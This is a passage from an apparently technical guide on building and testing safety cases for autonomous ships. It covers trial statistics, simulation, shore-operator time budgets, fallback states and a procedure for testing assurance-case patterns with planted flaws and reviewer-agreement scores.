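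Suppose an operator steps in five times in 500 trips. If all five interventions were to avoid a collision, the collision rate without the operator could be as high as about 2.1% of trips, at 95% confidence. If the operator took over because of a stuck gate on the quay, the count is irrelevant to collision avoidance. The record of each intervention should therefore include the positions, the ferry's planned next move and the operator's reason, so that testers can run the situation forward in a simulator and estimate what would have happened.

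The number of interventions also depends on how willing operators are to take over. Aarset (2026), in *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, reports two NTNU researchers' concern that penalising operators for taking control could influence critical decisions. A contract that rewards few interventions might lower the count by making operators wait, which would make the evidence unreliable and endanger passengers.

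### What 500 trips can show

Even with no accidents and no interventions, 500 trips would show little about rare events, for the same reason that a fleet would need hundreds of accident-free ship-years to show parity with conventional ships. If each trip independently has a probability *p* of an accident, the chance of completing *n* trips without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is the 95% upper bound:

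```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05     so     p ≈ 3/n

n = 500:             p ≈ 3/500 = 0.6% a trip
p = 1 in 100,000:    n ≈ 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 trips
```

A rate of 0.6% would mean an accident about every 170 trips, which ferry passengers would not accept. With Smogeli's 400 crossings, the bound is 0.75%. The ferry ran from Thursday to Sunday (Haugan, 2022, *NTNU trials world's first urban autonomous passenger ferry*), which works out to about 12 days and 42 trips a day. At that pace, it would need about 20 years of daily sailing to complete 300,000 trips.

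The calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the trips as independent trials with the same chance of failure. Five hundred crossings of one canal in one autumn share the same quays, much the same traffic and similar weather. They could not reveal a fault that appears only in snow or on the darkest winter nights. The bound also applies only to that software on that crossing. The 500 trips total about 50 kilometres, which the cargo ship would sail in less than three hours.

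Single demonstrations provide even less evidence. In October 2025 the river cruise ship *MS Lumière* sailed autonomously from dock to dock in the Netherlands, in a gale-force crosswind and with the captain supervising, as SWZ|Maritime's *River cruiser completes autonomous dock2dock voyage* (2025) reports. The engineering is impressive, but one success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95%.

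A builder can learn more from each trip by measuring encounters as well as accidents. Each encounter provides a closest distance and a comparison between the world model and a recording from an independent sensor. After 50 encounters, the builder could see whether position errors are larger than the planner can tolerate. Estimating a collision rate from these measurements requires a model, so this evidence also depends on the argument for the simulator.

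### Combining the evidence

Suppose the top claim requires fewer than one collision with a small boat in 100,000 voyages, and the ship has to give way to two such boats on each voyage. The ship can then collide in at most one crossing in 200,000. To support that with 95% confidence, the builder needs 600,000 simulated crossings without a collision, sampled to match the mix of crossings on the route. If each takes ten seconds of computing, 100 processors finish in about 17 hours.

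Doubt about the simulator can easily outweigh such a result. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out something important. Without trials at sea, the worst case is that the omission makes the ship hit the boat every time, which adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 per crossing. If the ship has also completed 299 varied crossings at sea without a failure, a failure rate above 1% is unlikely even if the simulator is wrong, so the added risk falls to roughly 1 in 100,000, which is still twice the limit. The builder could reduce it further with more sea trials or with better evidence for the simulator, such as G14.

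The figures are only illustrative, but they show why neither simulation nor sea trials provide enough evidence. Simulation can cover rare combinations of conditions, but only those its programmers thought of. Trials can reveal events the programmers did not think of, provided they happen fairly often. Neither method covers events that are both unforeseen and rare, so for such events the safety case has to argue from the design, for example from a separate monitor or a contract whose assumptions someone has checked.

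Glomsrud and colleagues include such reasons in their plan for the ferry, collecting observations of what a component does, insight into how it works, and circumstantial evidence about its developer's competence to build it. Løvoll and colleagues likewise see modular design, sea trials and simulation at several levels of detail as the only workable combination.

The author should also keep the results of failure searches separate from these calculations. A long search that finds no collision is good evidence that the ship has no easily reached weakness, but it can't be used to estimate a collision rate because the encounters were chosen for difficulty. Each failure found is a defeater, and the author has to fix the fault, exclude the conditions from the envelope or explain why the encounter could not happen.

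### What human testers still do

Automation changes the human tester's job from running tests to judging the results. Vasanthan and colleagues expect testers to configure the simulations, examine the automatic results, make spot checks and investigate odd cases by hand. Testers thereby learn where the system is weak and can judge how far to trust it. They also take on some of the navigator's responsibility, because a crewless ship has no officer aboard to correct a strange manoeuvre as it happens. A tester may be the last mariner to examine how the planner behaves before it is used in real traffic.

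Simple spot checks would find few of the errors made by the oracle, the program that passes or fails each run, though this argument rests on experience rather than a trial of how well testers do the job. Suppose the oracle wrongly passes one run in 1,000. In 600,000 runs, it would pass 600 bad manoeuvres. A tester who replays 100 passed runs at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one. Testers would do better to replay the runs that passed by the smallest margins, score every run with two oracles written by different teams, and review the runs on which the oracles disagree.

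Testers with experience at sea can also notice things that no measure covers. Vasanthan and colleagues warn that an autonomous ship might respond to a collision course differently from a human officer and confuse the people around it. A manoeuvre could meet every pass mark and still puzzle the motor boat's skipper, for instance if the ship turns and then slows down for no obvious reason. In staged night crossings, the builder could put an experienced mariner in the boat, in radio contact and ready to turn away, and ask when it became clear what the ship was doing. The answers would show whether 30 degrees at 6 minutes is "readily apparent" to someone in the boat.

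## Arguing for the people ashore and the fallback

The hazard-control pattern has an optional claim, G7, that a shore operator corrects a hazard within the time available. The cargo ship's case relies on G7 only for heavy rain, and the author has not yet developed it. A sentence such as "a qualified operator supervises the ship at all times" only describes a staffing plan, which is not enough to support G7. An operator can sit at the desk for a whole voyage and still not prevent a collision, because several things have to go right between the hazard and the ship's response.

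### Claims about the operator

```
G7 Goal: the shore operator corrects {hazard} within {time available}
   C15 Context: {ships per operator}, {length of shift}, {screens and alarms}
   S15 Strategy: argument over each step from the hazard
                 to the ship's response
      G15 Goal: an alert about {hazard} appears within {time}
      G16 Goal: the operator understands the alert within {time}
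      G17 Goal: the operator may give {command} without asking anyone
      G18 Goal: the link carries the alert and the command within {time}
      G19 Goal: these times add up to less than {time available}
```

G15 rules the operator out as a safeguard against the missing boat, because lookout software that has not noticed the boat raises no alert.

A written procedure can grant the authority claimed in G17. The master stays responsible for the ship under the MASS Code, so the procedure should list the commands an operator may give before reaching the master. The author should also check that the operators' contracts do not penalise them for intervening.

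G18 is weakest in heavy rain, the one hazard for which the case relies on the operator. Heavy rain also weakens some satellite signals, so the ship may lose its sensors and its link to the operator at the same time. The ship therefore has to slow down by itself, so that the operator can decide, with minutes to spare, whether it should wait, turn back or carry on.

The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, finds that unsafe operator actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when a safety case is most likely to rely on the operator.

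### A time budget for the crossing

Suppose the owner wants an operator to approve every avoiding turn. The operator has about 75 seconds to decide, from when the motor boat enters the world model at 1.5 nautical miles until the ship has to begin its turn at 1.2 nautical miles.

| Step | Seconds | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes a turn | 22 | 22 | Planner's share of the warning time |
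| The alert reaches the operator's screen | 2 | 24 | Envelope limit on link delay |
| The operator notices it and switches to this ship | 15 | 39 | Assumed |
| The operator works out what is happening | 40 | 79 | Assumed |
| The operator approves the turn | 10 | 89 | Assumed |
| The approval reaches the ship | 2 | 91 | Envelope limit on link delay |

The budget also assumes that the boat keeps its course and speed, that there is no other traffic to consider, and that the operator is at the desk and free. Even under these assumptions, the approval arrives about 15 seconds late, and the ship passes about 490 metres from the boat, slightly closer than its 500-metre minimum. If the operator first spends another minute on a different ship, the distance falls to about 380 metres. The envelope allows the link to drop out for up to 10 seconds, which the budget does not include.

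Earlier detection would help, but the range of the boat's light limits how early the cameras can detect it. To get approval and still turn six minutes before the closest approach, the ship would need the boat in its world model at about 1.8 nautical miles, so the cameras would have to pick up the light at about 1.9. In clear air, a light that only just complies with the rules is visible up to 2 nautical miles away. The ship should therefore turn without waiting for approval, and the operator should be able to intervene if something looks wrong.

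The three assumed figures add up to 65 seconds and need evidence from trials with real operators. To show with 95% confidence that operators finish within that time on at least 95% of occasions, the builder would need 59 independent trials in which the operator always finishes in time. The alerts should come unexpectedly, after several uneventful hours, because an operator expecting an alert will respond faster than one on an ordinary night shift.

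### The BOAUT trials

The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project, which ran from 2021 to 2022, asked whether autonomous ships could operate as safely as crewed ones with the support of an onshore monitoring centre. It examined how operators ashore can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act. Diagnosis is difficult because an autonomous ship deliberately leaves its planned track when it detects a hazard. On a chart, the cargo ship's turn away from the motor boat could look like a steering fault taking it towards the shore.

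The project's question can be written as an argument whose top claim is parity with crewed ships. The supporting claims, similar to G15 to G19, are that the centre detects a dangerous deviation, diagnoses it and acts in time. The centre's role is to help when a ship meets an emergency it cannot handle alone.

In *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) describe trials with eight operators from two Swedish government agencies, one responsible for maritime safety and traffic information and the other for road ferries. They set up a professional traffic-monitoring system with ten scenarios in which an autonomous ship got into trouble through component failures, unexpected conditions or both. In a three-hour session, each operator worked through three to five randomly chosen scenarios and explained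 their reasoning aloud.

Several operators did not follow up clear warnings because the situations looked routine. One dismissed an alert about a group of kayaks because they thought camera and radar should recognise them easily. When an interviewer pressed the point, the operator said that a nervous kayaker might turn back into the ship's path. Another removed a warning without realising that some of the ship's components had failed. This operator had noticed that the ship's new route ended in the wrong place, but thought that was easy to fix.

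These operators had extensive maritime experience, so such experience alone does not support G16. An operator also needs to know how the ship's software can fail. Any case that relies on a shore operator should include the defeater "The operator treats a real warning as routine", which frequent false alarms would make more likely.

The trials also raised the question of authority. One operator would slow the ship and then call whoever was responsible for decisions. The same operator thought operators should be able to drop the anchor if there was no time to call. But in Sweden, vessel traffic services, which monitor shipping and pass on information from shore, can only advise ships. A case that relied on such a service would fail at G17 unless the law changed or the owner gave the service the power to do more than advise.

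Asplund and Ulfvengren did not score the outcomes, because they wanted to learn how operators think. The sessions were unhurried, and the interviewers supplied extra information when operators asked for it. The trials therefore show ways supervision can fail, but not how often it fails or how long a response takes. Asplund and Ulfvengren also exclude cases where a ship is outside its design limits but does not detect this, since it would not signal an emergency.

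Asplund and Ulfvengren conclude that engineers, who normally show before release that a system satisfies its safety constraints, cannot do this for situations nobody foresaw. This affects how an author can argue G7. They recommend a steady flow of reports from operations back to the engineers, including events that other seafarers merely found odd. They also warn that a manufacturer worried about blame might switch off its information services in an emergency and leave the operator with only basic controls. The owner should rule this out in the purchase contract.

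### Whether explanations help

Better displays might shorten the 40 seconds an operator needs to work out what is happening. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tested contrastive explanations, which justify a manoeuvre by comparing it with an alternative. For the crossing, the display might read: "Turn 30° to starboard: passes the boat at 620 m. Hold course: collision."

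Their software generates such sentences from a planner that uses model predictive control. The planner gives every candidate manoeuvre a penalty score, the sum of seven parts that include collision risk, COLREG compliance and deviation from the planned course. The software finds the part on which the chosen manoeuvre beats the alternative by the most and puts it into words. It does this once for the original route and once for a manoeuvre a navigator might have expected, such as a turn to port.

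Four experienced deck officers each watched videos of four encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined the manoeuvre proposed in each. All four accepted it in the first two encounters. In the third, with two vessels approaching head-on, three declined because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break a COLREG rule. One officer declined in the fourth.

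The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. They also reported a higher workload. One officer ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough, while another thought explanations would help with several ships. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand. This makes sense for the cargo ship, since a single crossing boat is a simple encounter.

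The study was too small, and its conditions too easy, to justify a figure in the time budget. The officers could pause and rewind the video, and Jose and colleagues did not measure performance. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Jose and colleagues also acknowledge that novelty may have raised the ratings.

Explanations can help an operator judge a decision the system has made, but they don't help the operator notice one it should have made. The planner in the study had the exact positions of the other vessels. If the cargo ship's lookout missed the motor boat, the planner would propose no manoeuvre, and the operator would have no explanation to read.

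### How far the case should reach

In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) argue that safety assurance often concentrates on technical performance and neglects the people and organisations around the technology. They reviewed 22 demonstrator projects from a York research programme, seven in health and social care and three at sea, including BOAUT. Only one, on AI for ambulance calls, used a method for understanding the whole work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff, then sorted their findings into people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and external environment.

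Researchers could similarly spend several nights in the cargo ship's remote operations centre. They might find that one operator watches five ships, that shift changes coincide with the busiest traffic, or that staff silence an alarm that sounds too often. A detection score would measure none of this. Preston and colleagues add that operators who supervise several automated ships may lose skills, become overloaded and have a poor understanding of each ship's situation.

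The reviewers' evidence is weaker than their conclusion. All 22 projects came from one programme. The reviewers judged afterwards that many would have gained from a wider analysis, but they did not confirm this by redoing a project and finding a hazard that the first team had missed. They also have not yet built the assurance framework they recommend. But the crossing budget supports their main point, because its largest uncertainty is the person.

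*Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* (Twomey, 2025) extends the case further, with a top claim that covers the ship, its remote operations centre, the communication links, ports, pilots, traffic services, emergency services and other support on land. The supporting claims are that the developers have identified all the requirements, mitigated the hazards, and complied with regulations, standards and good practice from other industries. An independent assessor checks the result.

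Twomey's example of navigation lights shows why the boundary matters. On a crewed ship, somebody sees that a lamp has failed and switches to the spare. If an operator ashore controls the lights, both steps depend on the link to the ship and the centre's electricity. If the centre's main and backup supplies come from the same substation, a single fault there could cut both and leave a ship unlit at sea.

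A fire alarm at the centre is worse because everyone has to leave and can return only when the fire service allows it. Someone then has to transfer control to another centre and verify the transfer, or the ship has to manage alone. Twomey lists the times an author has to add up, including evacuation, transfer and verification, but doesn't say how long each takes. A fire drill would be an easy way to measure them.

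The practical objection is that such a case has no clear stopping point, because the centre depends on a substation, the substation on a power company, and the link on a satellite operator that may refuse to share its data. Twomey also wants a new case for each voyage, because the ports, links and operators change, but concedes that people may find this too complex or costly. The thesis leaves open who should produce and maintain the evidence. Its worked examples are analyses on paper, though one outside reviewer reported using the models to identify risks.

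Twomey proposes writing a separate case for each element and joining them for each voyage. Assurance contracts make this manageable. If the ship's case assumes a tug will arrive within 30 minutes and a port guarantees one only within 45, a reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing two lines, without rewriting either case.

An author can also limit the scope by including an outside element only if the case relies on it or if it can change what the ship does. A port belongs in the case because it can order the ship to anchor. The substation belongs only if the ship relies on the centre for its safety, so it can be left out if the ship controls its own lights and can reach a fallback state without help from shore. Removing a dependency in this way often takes less work than arguing about it for the life of the ship.

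### Why stopping is not always safe

A car that cannot continue can often pull over, but a ship has no equivalent of a hard shoulder. ISO's definition of a fallback state, which Twomey quotes, includes a note that being in one should not result in intolerable risk, so stopping the engines cannot be the fallback in every situation.

Suppose the cargo ship loses propulsion in a channel, 200 metres from the edge, and a 1-knot current pushes it sideways. It reaches the edge in about six and a half minutes. A ship half a mile behind at 10 knots reaches the point of the breakdown in three minutes. On the open coast, the envelope guarantees deep water for 1,100 metres on either side. At 1 knot, the ship drifts across that distance in about 36 minutes, so a tug 45 minutes away would arrive too late.

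| Fallback | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position with thrusters | Suitable thrusters, power and accurate position data | The original fault affects any of these |
| Drop anchor | Suitable depth and seabed, and a working release | The ship is over cables or pipelines, or a fastening jams with nobody aboard to free it |
| Drift | Clear water until help arrives | The ship is in a channel or near a shore downwind |
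| Slow down and head for safer water | A working lookout, propulsion and steering | The lookout is what failed |
| Hand control to another centre | A working link and a prepared operator | The link is what failed |

Anchoring is particularly difficult without a crew. Two leading anchor-handling companies told Twomey that they were reluctant to supply crewless ships because of the difficulty of automating the whole process, the risk of being unable to recover the anchor, and the cost. Rescue also needs planning, because the collision avoidance system may steer the ship away from the tug that has come to help. Rescuers need a way to switch the system off and to confirm that it is off.

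A fallback that protects one component can endanger the ship. Twomey gives the example of a system that cuts power to an electric propulsion unit to prevent overheating. In a crowded port, this may leave the ship without enough thrust to avoid a collision.

### Leaving the envelope

The last sentence of the top claim, about leaving the envelope, needs an argument of its own, which might look like this:

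```
G20 Goal: if the ship leaves {operational envelope}, it enters a
          fallback state without creating intolerable risk
   S20 Strategy: argument over each limit in {operational envelope}
      REPEAT for each limit
      G21 Goal: the ship detects that it is about to pass {limit}, or
                has passed it, in time to reach {fallback state}
      G22 Goal: a fallback state is available at every point on {route}
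      G23 Goal: that state does not depend on whatever has failed
      G24 Goal: the risk stays tolerable until {help arrives or
                conditions improve}
      G25 Goal: the ship keeps clear of other vessels while it enters
                and remains in that state
```

For G22, the author can divide the route into stretches and name a fallback for each, with a second choice in case the first is unavailable. If a stretch has none, the ship needs an escort there or a different route. G24 adds new conditions to the envelope, such as the distance to the nearest available tug. It also covers the signals for a vessel not under command. The ship has to show these if it can no longer manoeuvre as the COLREGs require, and it must switch them on itself if the centre has lost contact.

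Designers can easily overlook G25 because they often think about failures and encounters separately. Suppose the shore link drops for more than 10 seconds just as the motor boat reaches 1.2 nautical miles. The ship has left its envelope, and a simple program might cancel the planned turn and stop. If the ship slows steadily and takes ten minutes to stop, it will come within about 360 metres of the boat, whereas the turn would have kept it about 520 metres away. Losing the link does not affect the cameras, the planner or the rudder, so the ship should complete the turn, wait until the boat is past and clear, and only then stop.

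The case also has to cover the return to normal operation. Somebody has to establish why the ship left its envelope, check that the cause has gone and confirm who is in control. Twomey warns that restarting autonomy may put remote operators under pressure, particularly if the ship is blocking a port. The procedure should therefore state which checks they must not skip.

G21 remains the hardest claim to support, because the ship's traffic count leaves out any boat that the lookout misses. Neither the operator nor the fallback will help if nothing triggers them. The small-boat surveys used to set the envelope therefore have to support G21 as well, with a safety margin that allows for what the surveys missed.

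## Testing a pattern on real navigation tasks

The cargo ship's safety case now has argument structures for its hazards, simulator, shore operator and fallback states. One author filled them all in for one ship, so there is no evidence yet that another team could use them on another vessel, and testing ships can't provide it.

In 2026 the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN ran Robosys Automation's navigation software through DNV's 55 benchmark traffic situations. According to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software*, MARIN also tested it in dense traffic, near-shore waters, and encounters with fishing vessels and random traffic, and scored it for safe, predictable and COLREG-compliant decisions. Good scores would be evidence for a claim in a safety case, but they wouldn't show whether it was the right claim or whether the same argument structure would suit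 a different product. The same limits would apply to results from the Maritime Autonomy Assurance Testbed proposed for the UK, which Lloyd's Register and the National Physical Laboratory have agreed to develop, as PortNews' *Lloyd's Register and UK research institute sign three-year maritime autonomy pact* reports.

Testing a pattern shows whether different teams can use it on different systems and produce arguments that reviewers can judge. A pattern can pass this test even when the ship is unsafe. If nobody has tested the lookout on small boats at night, a good pattern leads the team to a visible gap where the night trials should be, rather than letting them finish the argument without noticing that the trials are missing.

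### York's four criteria

In 2011, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, set four criteria for software safety patterns:

- development teams can easily understand and apply them
- they are flexible enough for any safety-critical software
- the resulting argument focuses on how the software contributes to hazards
- it is easy to judge whether the argument is sufficient

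They then tried Hawkins and Kelly's catalogue, the source of the hazard-control pattern, on two systems. One was the Wildcat, a prototype off-road vehicle from BAE Systems that drives itself along a route marked with GPS points. If it loses the GPS signal, it estimates its position from motion sensors. The error in this estimate grows with time, so the vehicle could hit an obstacle that its planned route avoids.

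The researchers wrote part of an argument about this hazard, but almost immediately got stuck on the pattern's blank for how the software contributes to the hazard, which their requirements didn't describe. They had only a requirement that the vehicle keep to its last good path until the signal returned, which hardware or software could satisfy. They restated it as a failure of the software to plan a safe path when the vehicle loses GPS. The cargo ship's safety case could have the same problem if it used the requirement "the ship keeps a proper look-out in rain", which doesn't specify whether the radar, the neural network or the sensor monitor has to act.

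The other system was aircraft avionics software at an early stage of development. A controller produces the outputs, and a separate safety monitor blocks any critical output that would violate a listed safety property. The cargo ship would have a similar arrangement if a simple monitor checked a learned planner. The pattern calls for evidence at every level of the design that the software satisfies the safety properties. At one level, the team had planned only unit tests, which compare code with its own design specification. If the specification misstated a safety property, the code could pass every test and still be unsafe. The team had looked for new hazardous failures in the overall software architecture but not at the more detailed levels.

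Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the patterns met all four criteria, but the evidence is uneven:

| Criterion | Finding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to apply | Newcomers to the patterns found the Wildcat argument relatively easy, after some early confusion | The newcomers were researchers, not a development team |
| Flexible | The patterns suited a prototype vehicle and an avionics system | Each system had only one team, so nobody could compare two arguments about the same system |
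| Focused on hazards | The avionics developers noticed that much of their effort went into general quality work | There was no comparison with an argument written without the patterns |
| Easy to judge | The link between claims and evidence was clear | The study reports no independent reviewers who tried to judge the arguments |

Two of the evaluators, Hawkins and Kelly, had also written the catalogue. To their credit, the evaluators reported that unfamiliar users struggled, and they asked for clearer instructions, especially for large and complex cases.

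Later researchers have mostly published more patterns without much further testing. For *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017), trained master's students used an early version of a pattern in their coursework, and the researchers left an experiment with practitioners for future work. *Assurance case patterns on-line catalogue* collects 45 patterns, which its developers checked by restructuring an assurance case for medical devices. A survey, *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), found that only a few works included validation or practical evaluation.

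### "A Star to Steer By"

To try to fill this gap for ships, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and DNV announced "A Star to Steer By" in 2025, a four-year project worth £750,000. According to DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*, the partners will identify the basic safety requirements for AI-based navigation and turn them into "practical, validated assurance case patterns". The four-stage project should give the industry a roadmap that adapts academic papers into usable guidance.

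The York team of Ibrahim Habli, Colin Paterson and Philippa Ryan will write the patterns and test them in use cases based on AI navigation systems. They will look at each AI model individually and as part of its wider maritime surroundings. Odd Ivar Haugen leads the DNV team, which will help validate the requirements by checking that they are practical and meet the needs of operators and regulators. His team will work with the DNV staff who certify ships.

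This plan covers much of a pattern test. Several use cases would show how flexible the patterns are, and DNV's certification staff know what a reviewer needs. But York will both write the patterns and try them out, as it did in 2011. The announcement doesn't mention a separate team, such as engineers at a navigation supplier, filling in the patterns without help. DNV's checks on the requirements don't replace such a trial, because a sound requirement can still end up in a pattern that nobody outside York understands.

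The project was still at an early stage when the partners visited each other in early 2026. York's researchers presented what DNV calls "initial lines of enquiry". Neither of the doctoral students whom DNV is funding had begun. Oliver Crook will study assurance case patterns and Andrew Knowles will study AI that uses world models. (In AI research, a world model is usually a learned model that predicts how its surroundings will change, not the list of nearby objects that a ship's lookout produces.)

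As of 5 December 2026, the project does not appear to have published any patterns, which is unsurprising so early in its four years. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Maritime* page offers the general AMLAS and SACE guidance and lists three earlier projects, including BOAUT, but has no patterns for ship navigation. Anyone who needs one now has to adapt a general pattern and test it.

### The nearest published trials

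A few teams have built assurance cases for ships or their AI, and each covers part of what a pattern test needs. *Safety qualification process for an autonomous ship prototype* (2017) describes how researchers used a goal-based safety case to prepare a prototype for demonstration trials at sea, with the situational awareness system as their example. It shows that a safety case can organise the approval of such a system, but the same team devised the approach and applied it to one prototype.

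*Application of an Automotive Assurance Case Approach to Autonomous Marine Vessel Security* (Cobos, Miao and colleagues, 2022) compares car and ship regulations, analyses the safety and security requirements of autonomous vessels, and proposes a generic GSN case that covers both safety and cybersecurity. Including cybersecurity is useful because the hazard-control pattern has no branch for an attacker who feeds the ship false positions. A team adapting the generic case to a particular ship would have to look for assumptions that hold on roads but not at sea, such as that a vehicle in trouble can pull over.

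In an April conference talk, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026), an engineer at the defence company Thales UK, described applying York's AMLAS method to naval cameras. The assurance becomes stricter as the operator's role shrinks from approving each action to only supervising. This addresses a weakness in AMLAS, whose patterns don't specify when a case needs more evidence. The talk also covered two ways to find hazards: STPA for malfunctions, and SOTIF, a car-industry approach, for equipment that works as designed in conditions that don't suit it. The conference programme lists these topics but no results, so the talk shows that a naval supplier is interested in the method, but not that the method worked.

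SAFEMATE came closest to ordinary ship operations. In this 2021–2026 project, DNV, Kongsberg and the university NTNU developed an aid for the navigators of *Bastø VI*, a Torghatten ferry that crosses the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten. DNV's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping* describes a prototype in which machine learning detected and classified objects and conventional software worked out the route advice. The team logged hundreds of gigabytes of data a day to compare with the navigators' actions. One concern was that the software might combine camera and radar data wrongly and show one vessel as two.

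The project's aim seems to have narrowed. When DNV announced it, the system was meant to find threats and suggest a solution to the operator. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* describes a finished system that detects uncharted obstacles and notifies the navigator. A safety case is much easier to write for a warning than for a manoeuvre, since an officer on the bridge still decides what to do.

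The partners tested the system in simulators and on the ferry, and developed an assurance framework for it. The work also contributed to DNV's class notation for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The framework would be the most valuable result for other builders, but the Research Council of Norway's record of the 9.3 million kroner grant, *SAFE Maritime Autonomous TEchnology*, lists no publications. Until the partners publish the framework's argument, an outside team can't try it on another ship.

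*An Assurance Case Practice of AI-Enabled Systems on Maritime Inspection* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2024) builds a detailed case for software that helps surveyors judge the coating in a ship's ballast tanks. It derives requirements from the whole system down to the learned component, then collects test evidence from the component upwards. The cargo ship's lookout needs the same process, but a surveyor can look at a doubtful patch of corrosion again, whereas the planner has about 75 seconds to choose a turn. *Demonstrating a Model-Based Systems Engineering Approach* similarly follows a single use case, automatic mooring, through a proposed approval process.

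Twomey tried a method on four more varied problems: navigation lights, anchoring, a fire at the remote operations centre and loss of situational awareness. Independent reviewers then evaluated the work. Because Twomey both devised the method and applied it to all four problems, the thesis cannot show whether two people using it would produce the same argument.

### A test procedure

The procedure below draws on York's criteria, the gaps in these trials and two recent studies of software review. Nobody appears to have carried out all of it on a ship.

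1. The pattern's author finishes the drawing and the written notes, then stays out of the test.
2. The organiser chooses three unlike use cases and prepares a file for each, with the design, the operational envelope, the hazard list and the evidence.
3. The organiser plants five flaws in each file and keeps a sealed list of them.
4. Two teams that have no contact with each other fill in the pattern for all three use cases. They take the cases in different orders, since both will improve with practice.
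5. Each team logs its hours, every blank it left open and every change it made to the structure, with the reason.
6. Two reviewers from outside both teams judge each claim separately.
7. The organiser opens the list and scores the results.

The use cases should differ in which part is learned, who acts and what the surroundings are like. For the hazard-control pattern, they might be:

| Use case | Learned part | Who acts | What it tests |
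|---|---|---|---|
| Crewless cargo ship, night crossing | Lookout | The ship | A single encounter with clear limits |
| Crewed car ferry, obstacle alerts | Lookout | An officer on the bridge | An argument that ends in a warning |
| Crewless harbour boat, several vessels in a narrow channel | Planner | The ship | Limits that depend on other traffic |

The night crossing is the easiest of the three use cases for this pattern, because the pattern's author had that encounter in mind. At least two use cases should therefore be new to the author. Records from real operations would make the files more realistic. SAFEMATE's logs could provide data for the ferry case, if the partners released them, and BOAUT's emergency scenarios could help test the branch for the shore operator.

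A team may leave a blank open because it lacks the evidence to fill it or because it can't tell what belongs there. The team has to log which reason applies, because only unclear blanks should count as faults in the pattern. Those blanks mean that the pattern or its notes need rewriting.

#### Planting flaws

Planted flaws show whether filling in the pattern makes people notice problems. The file for the night crossing might contain these:

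- The lookout's contract promises a new position for the boat every second but puts no limit on its age.
- The times in the "night" detection report show that most approaches took place before sunset.
- The ship was empty during its turning trials, but the case relies on the results for a full load.
- Every boat in the detection trials had a steel hull.
- When the shore link fails, the ship cancels any turn in progress.

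A team exposes a flaw if it rejects the evidence, leaves the claim undeveloped or records the specific problem. The organiser has to guard against vague complaints, because a team that wrote "the data may be unreliable" under every claim might seem to have found every flaw.

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes a way to detect overly generous scoring. Researchers put defects into 47 software design documents and measured which of them AI reviewers reported. Judges matched the reviewers' findings to a shuffled list of these defects and six invented ones per document. A judge who credited a reviewer with finding an invented defect was being too generous. The scorer of a pattern test could use a similar list, with five decoys beside the five real flaws for each use case. A vague complaint would then tend to match decoys as well as real flaws.

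The organiser should mark every doctored file and destroy the copies afterwards, because a false trial report could otherwise end up in a real safety case.

#### Measuring whether reviewers agree

York's fourth criterion, that an argument is easy to judge, needs reviewers who work separately. Counting how often they agree is not enough, since two people who accept most claims will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

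```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a study of software that checks code against its specification, five expert reviewers each decided whether 18 reported problems were genuine. Pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time on average, but kappa was only 0.13, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Some of the disagreement arose because some reviewers judged whether a document was complete, when the issue was whether the software had derived the reported defect correctly.

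The reviewers in a pattern test should all get the same written question, such as "Could this claim still be false if everything below it were true?" They should answer it for each claim before they discuss any.

### Scoring a hypothetical test

Suppose the organiser sets the pass marks in advance and the test gives the results below. Where there are two numbers, the first is for team A and the second is for team B. The reviewers judged 40 claims per use case, 20 from each team.

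| Measure | Pass mark | Night crossing | Ferry alerts | Harbour channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear blanks, out of 40 | At most 4 per team | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 9, 11 |
| Changes to the structure | At most 3 per team | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 7, 4 |
| Planted flaws exposed, out of 5 | At least 4 per team | 5, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Decoys credited, out of 5 | At most 1 per team | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Reviewer agreement (kappa) | At least 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

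For the harbour channel, the reviewers agreed on 26 of the 40 claims, and each accepted 25:

```
Observed agreement:  26/40 = 0.650
Chance agreement:    0.625² + 0.375² ≈ 0.531
Kappa:               (0.650 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.25
```

The pattern passes for the night crossing and the ferry alerts but fails for the harbour channel. It works well for lookouts and badly for a learned planner among several vessels. The averages over all three use cases, 73% of flaws exposed and five unclear blanks per case, hide this difference and make the pattern look mediocre but easy to fix. The author should add the limit on learned planners to the applicability note at once, so that nobody uses the pattern for them in the meantime.

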